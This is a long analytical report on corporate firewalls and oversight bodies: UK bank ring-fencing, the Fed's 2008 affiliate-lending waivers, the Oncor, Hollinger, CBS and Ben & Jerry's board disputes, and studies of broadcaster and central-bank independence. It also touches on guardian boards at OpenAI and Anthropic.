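The Treasury's main proposed reform is a "growth allowance" that would let a ring-fenced bank enter business the fence now forbids, up to 10 per cent of its credit-risk-weighted assets (loans and similar exposures, with riskier ones counted more heavily). The Treasury estimates that the allowance could make up to £80 billion of finance available to British companies and infrastructure. Under the detailed plans that HM Treasury (2026) published in July, banks would measure the allowance over a 36-month average and disclose how they used it. They could also sell customers a wider range of derivatives. A retail bank could pass a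 surplus in its pension scheme to other schemes in the group, subject to conditions.

Norman (2026), in *Reeves to make next steps on ring-fencing at Mansion House*, reported that the consultation was expected to be one of Rachel Reeves's last acts as chancellor and that her successor would probably respond to it. The Treasury plans to put the final regulations to Parliament in 2027, once the Financial Services and Markets Bill has passed. The bill was at committee stage in the House of Commons in late November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

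The bill would shift some control of the ring-fence from ministers and Parliament to the PRA. At present the statute lists subjects on which the PRA must make rules, and ministers and Parliament must approve even small changes to the list of forbidden activities. The government wants to delete many of the compulsory subjects and let the PRA drop rules whose purpose other regulation already serves. It would also move much of the detail on forbidden activities into the PRA's rulebook, where the regulator could waive it for a particular bank. The core structure would stay in the statute. These changes would make it easier to close loopholes, but also to loosen the rules when banks complain.

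The Conservative opposition wants to abolish ring-fencing. In July, its spokesman in the House of Lords moved an amendment to repeal the regime, saying that it cost banks about £1.5 billion a year and that newer rules for handling failing banks had made it redundant. Another peer answered that Sir Keith Skeoch, whose independent panel reviewed the regime for the last Conservative government, had advised against abolition (Westminster Brief's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026)). Skeoch's panel had found in 2022 that ring-fencing made the big retail banks more resilient.

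### When the Federal Reserve let banks lend to their affiliates

American regulators have had to decide during a crisis whether to enforce a similar limit. Section 23A of the Federal Reserve Act restricts what a bank may do for its affiliates, the other companies under the same owner. The bank may lend to any one affiliate, or buy assets from it, only up to 10 per cent of the bank's capital, and up to 20 per cent for all affiliates together. A bank with $100 billion of capital could therefore lend at most $10 billion to the group's securities firm, and it would need collateral for the loan. The law let the Federal Reserve grant exemptions it found to be in the public interest.

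In August 2007, as investors were abandoning securities backed by American mortgages, the Federal Reserve allowed Citibank and Bank of America each to lend up to $25 billion to their groups' securities firms. The loans were meant to let those firms finance customers who held such securities. On 14 September 2008, the day before the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve announced an exemption that let every insured bank finance securities its affiliates normally paid for with very short-term loans from the market. The exemption was due to expire at the end of January 2009, but the Federal Reserve extended it to October.

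Saule Omarova, a law professor, argued in 2011 that such exemptions had let banks pass the benefits of their public safety net to sister companies, which section 23A was meant to prevent. The Federal Reserve had a serious defence, which was that if the securities firms had been forced to sell everything at once, prices would have fallen further and the banks would have suffered too. But a limit on lending to sister companies matters most when those companies cannot borrow elsewhere, and the regulator removed it at that point. The minister who released The Times from its undertakings in 2022 had likewise weighed an old promise against the finances of the business.

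Congress kept exemptions after the crisis, but in 2010 it gave other agencies a say in granting them. To exempt a national bank, the Federal Reserve must now act jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises such banks. It must also give the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation 60 days to object. The corporation repays depositors when a bank fails, so it has a strong interest in whether a loan to an affiliate is safe.

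### A bank that lent to its owner's companies

Wyelands Bank in Britain was far too small for the ring-fencing rules to apply. The steel magnate Sanjeev Gupta bought it in 2016, and it took savings from the public while financing businesses linked to his group, GFG Alliance. Like any British bank, it still faced a limit on its exposure to one set of connected borrowers, normally a quarter of its capital.

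In March 2021 the PRA ordered Wyelands to repay its depositors. Two years later it published findings that the bank had broken the limit on large exposures, misreported its capital and lacked proper governance and risk controls. The bank had also failed to keep WhatsApp messages as required. The PRA said it would have fined Wyelands £8.5 million, but censured it publicly instead because the bank was winding down. GFG has denied wrongdoing.

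A limit on lending to connected companies depends on the bank admitting which companies are connected. At Wyelands, the people making that judgement worked for the owner whose group stood to benefit. The regulator eventually protected the savers, but it had to close the business after the loans had been made. The bank had no money to pay its penalty.

### The Texas utility that stayed out of its parent's bankruptcy

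Oncor, which owns power lines serving about ten million Texans, has been through the kind of failure that British ring-fencing is designed for. In 2007 a group of private equity investors bought its parent, TXU, largely with borrowed money, and renamed it Energy Future Holdings. To win acceptance in Texas, they agreed to separate Oncor from the rest of the company. Independent directors, who could withhold dividends, held a majority on Oncor's board, and Oncor did not guarantee its parent's debts. In 2008 it sold nearly 20 per cent of itself to outside investors, who had their own seats on the board and reason to object if cash went to the parent.

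Energy Future Holdings filed for bankruptcy in April 2014 with more than $40 billion of debt. Its subsidiary Oncor did not file, and kept running the network and borrowing in its own name while the parent's creditors fought over the rest of the group. The ring-fence clearly helped, since the creditors had no claim on Oncor's power lines. They also had little reason to challenge the ring-fence, because the parent's stake in a healthy Oncor was the most valuable thing they could sell.

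The harder test came with the attempted sale of Oncor. NextEra Energy, a large Florida utility group, agreed to buy it in a deal worth about $18 billion, but wanted control over the board and objected to the minority investors' power to block dividends. NextEra told the Public Utility Commission of Texas that it would not go ahead with those restrictions in place. It was financially strong and could argue that protections designed for a heavily indebted parent no longer made sense. The commission rejected the sale in April 2017, finding that it was not in the public interest.

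Refusing was easier for the commission than it would have been for the Federal Reserve in 2008. Oncor was healthy, and most of the cost of delay fell on the parent's creditors rather than on the Texas customers the commission serves. The Federal Reserve was responsible for the markets that a refusal would have hurt. Still, the commissioners turned down a solvent buyer without knowing whether a better one would appear. Sempra Energy of California made an offer that August and accepted a majority of independent directors on Oncor's board. The commission approved the deal in March 2018.

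## What happens when an oversight board with legal power fights a controlling owner?

In Texas, a state commission rejected a buyer who wanted control of Oncor's board. The independent directors of Hollinger International, CBS and Ben & Jerry's had no regulator to block their owners, and each group went to court against its owner. Hollinger's directors won in 2004. CBS's directors settled in 2018, after a judge refused to protect them from their owner in advance. By January 2026, every independent director of Ben & Jerry's had lost or given up their seat.

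In all three disputes the owner rewrote the bylaws, which set out how a company's board works and rank below its charter. A shareholder with enough votes can often do this by signing a document, without calling a meeting.

### Hollinger: an owner who had signed a contract

Hollinger International published The Daily Telegraph, the Chicago Sun-Times and The Jerusalem Post. Conrad Black, who built the group, controlled it through a chain of holding companies. One of them, Hollinger Inc. of Canada, held 30.3 per cent of the shares but 72.8 per cent of the votes, because most of its shares carried ten votes each. Black's own stake, traced through the chain, was around 15 per cent. If the company overpaid him by $100, other people bore about $85 of the cost.

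In May 2003 the investment firm Tweedy Browne, a large shareholder, asked the board to investigate more than $70 million that Black and three other executives had received for promising not to compete with businesses the company had sold. Black had picked most of the outside directors and knew them personally, but the board brought in new directors and formed a special committee that could investigate and sue in the company's name.

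By November Black faced accusations of self-dealing. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Hollinger International v. Black* (2004), he could have used his votes to remove the whole board, at the risk of an immediate lawsuit. Instead he signed a contract in which he agreed to resign as chief executive, repay certain sums, and stay on as chairman to lead a search for the best deal for all the shareholders, such as a sale of the company or some of its newspapers. He also agreed not to sell the holding company during the search, except in narrow circumstances.

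Black was soon negotiating secretly with the Barclay brothers, British businessmen who wanted The Daily Telegraph. They had offered to buy the paper from the company, and had also suggested buying Hollinger Inc.'s shares in the company. But under the charter, those shares lost their extra votes if an outsider bought them without making the same offer to all shareholders. The charter had no such rule for a sale of Hollinger Inc. itself, and Black steered the brothers towards buying it.

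In January 2004 the special committee sued Black for self-dealing. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which was threatening to sue the company, agreed to a court order that protected the committee's work. If shareholders elected new directors without the support of 80 per cent of the existing ones, the committee's adviser would become a special monitor and take over its powers. Black could therefore no longer end the inquiry by replacing the board. On 17 January the directors removed him as chairman, and that evening he faxed the company to say that he would sign a deal with the Barclays the next day.

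The board then formed a second committee of every director except Black, his wife and one close associate to decide how to respond to the sale. Within days, Black used Hollinger Inc.'s votes to change the bylaws. The changes dissolved the new committee and cut the special committee back to its original powers. They also required unanimous board approval for any important decision, including the sale of assets worth more than $1 million, which gave Black a veto because he was still a director.

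The dissolved committee met anyway. On 25 January it adopted a "poison pill", which would make a takeover prohibitively expensive for the Barclays by letting other shareholders buy new shares at a discount. The plan would take effect only if a court approved it.

The judge, Leo Strine, first ruled that the bylaws were lawful. The company had argued that only directors could abolish a committee that directors had created. Strine disagreed, because the statute ranks bylaws above board resolutions. In an earlier case, *Frantz*, the state's Supreme Court had upheld bylaws that required every director to attend and agree before the board could act. So as far as the statute goes, a majority shareholder can use a bylaw to abolish a committee created only by a board resolution.

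Strine struck the changes down on a different ground, the duty of loyalty. Delaware judges can set aside a lawful step that breaches it. Under a 1971 precedent, "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible". Strine found that Black had broken his contract, hidden the Barclays' interest from his fellow directors and used confidential company information for his own deal. The bylaws were the last step, meant to stop the directors from undoing the damage.

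Black's side replied that a majority shareholder may protect his control, as the one in *Frantz* had done. Strine answered that the shareholder in *Frantz* had done nothing wrong. Hollinger Inc. could still vote its majority in any election, and lost only the power to paralyse the board between elections. Strine also blocked the sale to the Barclays and let the poison pill stand for a limited time. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the ruling on 19 April 2005, according to Delaware Litigation's *Supreme Court Affirms Chancery Court in Hollinger Case* (2005).

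The directors showed some courage. During the dispute Black told them he knew where two of them had personal assets he could seize, and he later sued several of them for defamation in Canada. But a large shareholder and a federal regulator were pressing them hard to oppose him, and doing nothing would have been risky.

The legal victory was also narrow. Strine noted that Black would probably have been within his rights to sell the holding company if he had not signed the contract and had been open with the board.

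### CBS: who gets to move first?

Shari Redstone's family company, National Amusements, held about 79.6 per cent of the votes at the American broadcaster CBS but only 10.3 per cent of the economic stake. It had similar control of Viacom, a media company that was part of the same business as CBS until 2005. Every year since then, CBS had told investors that most of its directors would be independent. Its directors later said this was meant to reassure people wary of buying into a company the Redstones controlled.

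Redstone pressed for a merger of the two companies in 2016 and again in January 2018. A special committee of five independent CBS directors considered the second proposal. On 13 May 2018 it concluded that the merger would be bad for every shareholder except National Amusements, and it feared that Redstone would replace the board and force the deal through.

The committee proposed to take away her control first. CBS would pay a dividend in voting shares to all its shareholders, including the many with non-voting shares. Nobody's economic stake would change, but National Amusements' voting power would fall from about 80 per cent to 17 per cent. The directors argued that the company's charter allowed this, and said the dividend would take effect only if the Delaware courts approved it. The board was due to vote on 17 May.

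On 14 May CBS and the committee asked the Court of Chancery to stop Redstone from replacing directors or changing the bylaws before the vote. The court set a hearing for 2 p.m. on 16 May. About an hour before the hearing, National Amusements announced that it had already changed the bylaws. A dividend would now need the approval of 90 per cent of the directors, at two meetings at least twenty business days apart. Three of the fourteen directors represented National Amusements, so the other eleven, 79 per cent of the board, could no longer pass the dividend on their own.

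The judge, Andre Bouchard, said, "I've never seen anything quite like what's transpired here" (Associated Press, 2018). He issued a temporary order keeping things as they were overnight, then lifted it the next day and refused the committee's request.

Bouchard gave his reasons in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc., et al* (2018). He thought the directors had a plausible claim that Redstone had breached her duties, particularly since CBS had advertised its independent board. They alleged, for example, that she had told a potential buyer of CBS not to make an offer. But no court had ever granted an order like the one CBS wanted, and a court may issue this kind of emergency order only to prevent harm that it could not repair later. Bouchard thought he could repair the harm in this case. He could strike down the new bylaw if it proved unfair,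 reverse an improper removal of directors, and provide a remedy for a merger that breached her duties.

Bouchard also saw a conflict in Delaware's precedents. Under one line of cases, a controlling shareholder is entitled to advance warning of a plan to dilute it, so that it can remove the directors first. Another line suggests that directors may sometimes dilute a controlling shareholder who is about to abuse its position. If the first rule always applies, directors will almost never get to use the power suggested by the second. Bouchard acknowledged that a court might give a board "breathing space" to act in the right case, but he did not grant it in this one.

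Both sides claimed success. National Amusements called the ruling a vindication of its rights, according to StreamTV Insider's *Court denies CBS’s request for restraining order against Shari Redstone*, while CBS (2018) pointed to the court's finding that it had a plausible case.

They settled that September, before any court decided whether the dividend or the 90 per cent bylaw was valid. The committee had delayed the merger of CBS and Viacom by more than a year, but the companies combined in December 2019 with the Redstones still in control.

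CBS's directors were in a weaker position than Hollinger's. Redstone had not signed a contract giving up any of her powers, and no court had found that she had deceived anyone. The directors were also asking for much more: Strine had restored the powers Hollinger's board had before Black changed the bylaws, whereas the CBS committee wanted time to take away most of the owner's votes. Bouchard said judges can undo an owner's misconduct afterwards, but conceded that the litigation is slow, expensive and messy, so directors facing a determined owner may well prefer to settle.

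### Ben & Jerry's: a board that chose its own members

Unilever, the British consumer-goods group, bought the Vermont ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. The founders had mixed business with progressive causes, and to get the deal Unilever agreed to an unusual board. Unilever filled two of the eleven seats, and independent directors held the other nine. The independent directors elected their own successors and could lose their seats only if a majority of them asked for it.

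The independent directors had more formal power than any newspaper committee. They had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the essential integrity of its brand, and they could block any use of the trademark they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. But Unilever chose the chief executive after consulting one or two directors, and the chief executive ran everything else, including the staff and the website.

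*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. The account is critical, and Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. For two decades the two sides kept their disagreements private, although the directors sometimes considered suing. The directors say that in 2008 they persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont.

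The board and the owner fell out over Israel. Avi Zinger, a local businessman, had made and sold the ice cream there under licence since the late 1980s, including in the territories Israel has occupied since 1967. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in the Israeli settlements. But Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers because of where they live, so Zinger could not stop selling in the settlements while still selling in Tel Aviv.

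On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. It added that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had inserted that line against the board's wishes, and the directors had to go to NBC to say that the statement did not reflect their position.

Politicians in Israel and the United States condemned the decision, at least half a dozen American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the rights to the brand's Hebrew name and the right to register an Arabic one. He could then sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely without a licence.

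The independent directors sued in July, after the transfer had gone through. They settled in December 2022 without getting it reversed. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million over two years to human-rights and humanitarian groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, with Unilever's consent, which it could not unreasonably withhold. It also agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, a promise the two sides later turned into $2 million a year for at least ten years.

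This settlement led to the next dispute. Mittal picked two groups that support boycotting Israel, Unilever rejected them, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the rejection reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had withheld payments and blocked four attempts to speak publicly about the conflict. They later alleged that it had also suppressed criticism of Donald Trump. Unilever denied the claims.

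Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, left in March 2025. The directors said Unilever had ousted him for supporting the company's activism, while Unilever said he had resigned voluntarily. The dispute resembles those over departing editors. A veto over his departure would have settled it, but the merger documents didn't give the directors one. That June Unilever also cut off the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year, saying its trustees had resisted basic oversight.

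### How the owner emptied the board

In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands into a new listed company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. By January 2026 only the two company appointees were left on the board.

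The articles still said that only independent directors could remove one another, but Magnum got around this rule by changing who was eligible to serve. It could do so because the board's composition depended on bylaws that the owner could amend. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) had recently concluded that the board's composition protected the company's mission far better than contractual promises did, which was a fair reading of the first 25 years.

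The former directors asked a federal court in New York to let them challenge the new rules. On 21 August 2026 the judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He held that the merger agreement did not entitle the independent directors or the foundation to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. They could still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own right over missed payments.

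Five days later, Ben & Jerry's said it had chosen three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation entirely. Co-founder Ben Cohen called the appointments improper, while a company spokesperson said the merger agreement required them (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Cohen had already said that Magnum was destroying the brand's future by stopping it from criticising Trump (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum*). Magnum says Ben & Jerry's is still a bold voice for social justice.

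Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation in San Francisco. In September, Magnum accused her of being abusive and discriminatory as chair and of fostering a toxic culture, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry’s Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). No court had decided by then whether the new term limits were valid. If the former directors win that point, Magnum may have to reconsider who sits on the board, but its new directors will already have been running the social mission for some time.

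Black and Redstone both controlled companies with public shareholders and owed those shareholders a duty of loyalty, which Delaware judges were ready to enforce. Unilever owned all of Ben & Jerry's, so no other investor could bring such a claim. The Ben & Jerry's directors could enforce only what the merger agreement allowed, which Castel read as less than they had assumed.

### Should investors be able to remove the guardians?

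Fried and Reiter draw a broader lesson from Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors they call "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning people who choose their own successors and may sacrifice investors' profits for a social purpose. Critics usually predict that such people will do too little, because they need investors' money and have to work with managers who want to grow. Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much. Nobody can dismiss them or design a bonus that rewards them for pursuing an open-ended goal such as justice, so little stops them from harming both the investors and the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

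Fried and Reiter count only three companies where investors coexist with guardians whose mission was sharply at odds with profit from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and took him back within days, which they regard as a second case of "double trouble". Anthropic has a "kill switch", which lets a large enough majority of shareholders end the guardians' role. Fried and Reiter think the threat of its use will make guardians more careful, and that investors can use it if caution fails. They concede that it also makes the guardians more likely to do too little.

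The harm to investors is hard to measure. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever, then worth about $150 billion, lost almost $10 billion in market value in a very short period around the July 2021 announcement. But Unilever also published disappointing results that week, and the news report they cite attributed the fall to rising commodity prices. The $10 billion is the whole drop, and they don't estimate how much of it the announcement caused.

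*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts Unilever's loss at $20 billion to $26 billion, with its shares down 8 per cent in the first week and by more than a fifth over six months. The longer the period, the more other causes could have contributed to the fall. By early 2022 investors were also unhappy about Unilever's failed attempt to buy the consumer-health business of the drugmaker GSK, and press coverage linked the chief executive's later departure to that bid and to the arrival of an activist investor. The states that sold their holdings had owned almost $1 billion of Unilever securities, less than 1 per cent of the company's value. The lawsuits, investigations and hostile senators certainly cost Unilever something, but nobody has shown that the amount was in the billions.

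The claim that the directors defeated their own mission is stronger. They wanted the ice cream out of the occupied territories, and Zinger can now sell it there permanently. But Unilever gave Zinger that right over their objections. The directors could withhold a licence and issue a statement, while Unilever held the assets and employed the staff. The outcome could equally support giving such directors more power, for instance by having them hold the trademarks. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

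Judging the board by its worst decision also leaves out what its members say it achieved. They say it saved the Waterbury factory. It got Unilever to promise $5 million in donations and at least $20 million for Palestinian almond farmers, although the directors say Unilever has not paid all of it. Fried and Reiter think the directors extracted the promised money by making trouble, but anyone who thinks the company's social mission should include helping the farmers will count it as a success.

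Whether the directors exceeded their mandate in 2021 depends on what the mission was. Fried and Reiter argue that it historically covered matters such as sustainable farming and philanthropy, and that the articles required it to be "nonpartisan". On that view, the directors did exceed their mandate. But the same passage of the articles commits the company to eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities", and the merger agreement allowed the mission to evolve. A narrower mandate, or a quick way to get a ruling on its limits, might have prevented the dispute without letting Unilever dismiss anyone.

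Fried and Reiter acknowledge that three companies are a very small sample, and do not claim that guardians always fail. Ben & Jerry's itself went two decades without open conflict. It also may not be a clear example of guardians whom nobody can remove, since Magnum found a way to remove directors within days of the spin-off. Fried and Reiter answer that the term limits are still under challenge, and that for more than four years everyone, including Unilever, treated the directors as unaccountable.

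A kill switch has a further problem when the owner controls the votes. Black had 72.8 per cent of the votes at Hollinger and Redstone had 79.6 per cent at CBS, so either could have met a two-thirds threshold alone. If Black could have dissolved Hollinger's special committee by such a vote, without court review, he could have ended an investigation into payments to himself. The outside shareholders, who owned most of the company, would have had no say. A vote that excluded the controlling shareholder and its allies would protect ordinary investors from reckless guardians without letting the owner escape scrutiny.

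## Which features separate the firewalls that held from those that failed?

Three firewalls clearly stopped an owner or a would-be owner. Reuters' trustees made Rupert Murdoch sell his excess shares, a Delaware judge blocked Conrad Black's sale of Hollinger's parent, and Texas regulators kept NextEra out of Oncor. In other cases, the owner often won despite written protections that looked just as strong.

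In the table, "yes" means the feature was in place during the dispute, "part" means it had a gap, and a dash means it played no visible role or nobody has reported on it. The table omits British ring-fenced banks because there is no public record of one of their boards refusing its parent.

| Dispute | Consent before the act | Covers forced resignation | Owner does not pick members | Own money and advisers | Information by right | Owner cannot amend alone | Outside enforcer acted | Free to speak publicly | Defiance costly to owner | Result |
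|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Times, 1982 | Yes | No | Part | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Editor left |
| The Times, 2012–13 | Part | No | Part | No | No | Yes | No | No | Part | Owner's editors stayed, titles kept apart |
| Wall Street Journal, 2008 | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Editor left, contract improved |
| Les Echos, 2023 | Part | No | Yes | – | – | – | No | Yes | No | Editor left |
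| Le Monde, 2018–19 | No | – | Yes | – | No | – | No | Yes | Part | Newsroom won a limited veto |
| Reuters, 1984 | Automatic limit | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Murdoch sold |
| Reuters, 2007 | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Trustees agreed in return for promises |
| Super Micro, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Auditor's reasons public, finance chief stayed |
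| US bank lending limits, 2007–08 | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes | No | – | – | Regulator waived the limits |
| Oncor, 2017 | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Buyer turned away |
| Hollinger, 2004 | Part | – | Part | Yes | Part | No | Yes | – | Yes | Sale blocked |
| CBS, 2018 | No | – | No | Yes | – | No | No | – | Part | Merger delayed, then completed |
| Ben & Jerry's, 2021–26 | Part | No | Yes | – | – | No | No | Part | Part | Independent directors gone |

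Anyone filling in such a table knows how each dispute ended and will be tempted to find a gap in the firewall wherever the owner won. Four of the thirteen rows involve Murdoch, so those outcomes may have depended as much on him as on the firewalls. Comparing disputes that differ mainly in one respect is more informative than counting the yeses.

### Pairs of similar disputes

Murdoch's companies removed Harold Evans from The Times in 1982 and Marcus Brauchli from The Wall Street Journal in 2008 in much the same way. They persuaded each editor to resign, so the body whose consent was needed to remove him never got to vote. Only the Journal's committee had its own money, information and right to publish, but these powers did little to keep an editor whom the owner could persuade to resign. They may have helped the committee get a better contract afterwards.

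Black at Hollinger and Shari Redstone at CBS both rewrote the bylaws to limit what the directors could do. The same Delaware court stopped Black but declined to restrain Redstone. Black had also broken a contract, and the CBS directors were asking the court for much more, so comparing the cases doesn't show how much difference an enforcer makes. But Hollinger's directors could hardly have won without the court, since Delaware's corporate statute allowed Black to abolish their committee.

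The Federal Reserve relaxed its limit on lending to sister companies in 2008, while the Texas commission refused to weaken Oncor's firewall in 2017. Both had the legal power to refuse, but refusing was much riskier for the Federal Reserve. John Biffen, the minister who found no breach at The Times in 1982, also had something to lose by enforcing the rules. One can therefore guess whether an enforcer will act by asking what it would lose by doing so.

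Reuters had the same founders share in 1984 and 2007, but the trustees used their powers against Murdoch and gave Thomson an exemption, mainly because the agency needed money by 2007. A strong veto does not help much when its holders think the owner's plan is the least bad option.

Another pair of cases comes from American government. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on President Trump's attempts to fire two officials whom federal law protected from removal without cause. Sherman (2026) reported in *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* that the court upheld Rebecca Slaughter's dismissal from the Federal Trade Commission and overturned a 91-year-old precedent. Presidents may now fire the heads of independent agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, can keep her job while she contests her dismissal. The court said that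 Trump had not given her the protections she was entitled to, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court blocks Trump, for now, from firing Fed Board member* (2026).

Slaughter lost, although her case seemed stronger than Cook's. Trump had given no reason for firing Slaughter, but he had justified firing Cook with an allegation of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The court treated the Federal Reserve as a special institution, and this mattered more than the wording of the statutes.

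### What larger samples show

There are too few company disputes to analyze statistically, but researchers have compared the independence that many public bodies have on paper with the independence they have in practice. Politicians are in roughly the same position toward these bodies as an owner is toward a company.

Hanretty (2009), in *The Political Independence of Public Service Broadcasters*, studied 36 broadcasters in democracies and their 266 chief executives. Nobody can observe every editorial decision, so he measured how often the chief executive changed. Turnover is one divided by the average tenure in years, or 0.2 if chief executives last five years on average. Vulnerability is the share of changes of government that brought a new chief executive within six months. The independence score is 1 minus the average of turnover and vulnerability, so a broadcaster with a turnover of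 0.2 and a vulnerability of 0.4 would score 1 − (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7. The Swiss broadcaster scored 0.96, the BBC 0.89 and Bulgarian state television 0.27.

Hanretty also rated each broadcaster's legal protection from 0 to 1, using items such as the length of terms, who appoints and dismisses the leadership, and whether funding rises automatically. Going from the weakest protection in the sample (0.15) to the strongest (0.82) was associated with a gain of about 0.28 in independence, roughly the difference between the BBC and Czech television. Broadcasters were also more independent in countries where people bought more newspapers, which Hanretty used as a rough sign of professional journalism. With an adjustment for former communist countries, these factors explained just over half of the variation in independence. The effect of legal protection narrowly missed statistical significance when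 Hanretty added political polarisation and the partisanship of the civil service.

Some of this association is built in, because short terms both lower the legal score and raise turnover. Italy's Rai scored 0.81 under its 1975 law and 0.42 under a 1993 law that gave its board two-year terms. Hanretty's legal rating also averages all the protections, although other researchers had argued that politicians attack the weakest one. The data could not settle this, because countries that protected appointments well nearly always protected broadcasters from other sanctions too. The company disputes fit those researchers' view better. The Journal's committee had most of the features in the table, and News Corporation used the one gap.

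Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, applied similar measures to 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries, with 321 heads. Legal independence had almost no correlation with actual independence (0.03), but it had a modest effect once they adjusted for other differences between countries. A one-standard-deviation increase in legal independence raised actual independence by about 0.2, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.82. A one-standard-deviation improvement in the rule of law, about the difference between Spain and Britain, raised it by around 0.5. Regulators were also more independent where politicians needed the agreement of more parties to act against them.

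The evidence on departures is much like that from the newspaper cases. Governments rarely dismissed anyone outright, and "most chief executives tend to jump before they are pushed". Even more often, governments waited for a term to end and declined to renew it.

Researchers first measured independence by turnover in studies of central banks. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored the legal independence of central banks in up to 72 countries over four decades and compared the scores with inflation, which an independent bank should keep low. Greater legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of governors predicted inflation better. This suggests that practice departs further from the law in developing countries.

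However, turnover is a disputed measure. *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?* (Dreher, de Haan and Sturm, 2007) used data from 137 countries and found that high inflation made central bank governors more likely to be replaced. Turnover may therefore partly reflect bad results rather than cause them.

More recently, Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, used news reports to assess the reasons for 132 changes of governor in 28 countries or currency areas between 2000 and 2024. They judged 38 per cent of the changes to be politically motivated. The share was 48 per cent in emerging economies and 13 per cent in advanced ones. Governors who left in politically motivated changes had served 3.4 years on average, against 6.1 years for the rest. The frequency of politically motivated changes was only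 very weakly related to the central bank's legal independence.

Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, examined 316 appointments of governors in 57 countries from 1985 to 2020. They used biographies, press coverage and a survey of academic economists to judge how close each governor was to the government. Appointments did not become more independent as laws on central bank independence improved. When reforms protecting governors came with more power over policy or the bank's finances, governments tended to choose closer allies. This happened less in countries under outside constraints, such as applying to join the European Union or receiving support from the International Monetary Fund. An owner who can no longer give an editor orders has a similar reason to choose editors more carefully.

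Politicians may also change the law. In *Ruling Party Personalism and Central Bank Independence*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied democracies from 1991 to 2020. They found that governments whose party was built around its leader were more likely to put public pressure on the central bank and to start legal changes that reduced its independence.

None of these studies concerns commercial owners. Politicians can lose elections to opponents with different views, whereas a proprietor can outlast several sets of directors. If anything, this should make it harder for a company's firewall to last.

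### Could something else explain the results?

Owners may respect a firewall because looking independent is profitable. This probably explains some of the years without open conflict, such as those at Reuters under the Thomson family. It cannot explain Reuters in 1984, Hollinger or Oncor, where an owner or bidder lost something it clearly wanted. Nor does it predict what Jeff Bezos did at The Washington Post, where mass subscription cancellations did not change his mind.

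Strong individuals are a better rival explanation. The London directors worked under much the same undertakings in 1982 and 2013, but in 1982 they waited for someone to call on them, and in 2013 they refused the company's choice. Cukierman and colleagues also list the personalities of key people among the influences on a central bank's real independence. Yet determined people lost at CBS and Ben & Jerry's because the owner could outmanoeuvre them, and the Journal's committee had ample powers that it chose not to use. Character seems to decide whether an oversight body uses its powers, so a firewall needs both strong people and adequate powers.

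The bias towards public disputes probably makes the table undervalue consent rights, because a good one may lead an owner to drop a plan before anyone hears of it. The table probably overvalues speaking out, because disputes reach the record when somebody speaks. The studies of broadcasters and central banks largely avoid this bias because they count every head of each institution, whether or not there was a dispute. They can still miss people who leave early to avoid one. Hanretty noted that three heads of America's Corporation for Public Broadcasting resigned in the July before closely fought presidential elections, and the measure of vulnerability missed all three.

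### How much confidence each feature deserves

This ranking applies to newspapers, audit committees, banks and company boards. It starts with the features that seem to matter most and have the best evidence.

1. An outside enforcer willing to act deserves fairly high confidence. Hollinger and Oncor support it, as do the findings on the rule of law and on central banks under outside constraint. Reuters in 1984 shows that it is not always necessary, because the trustees could enforce the limit themselves. "Willing" is also partly a judgement made afterwards, unless one asks beforehand what enforcement would cost the enforcer.

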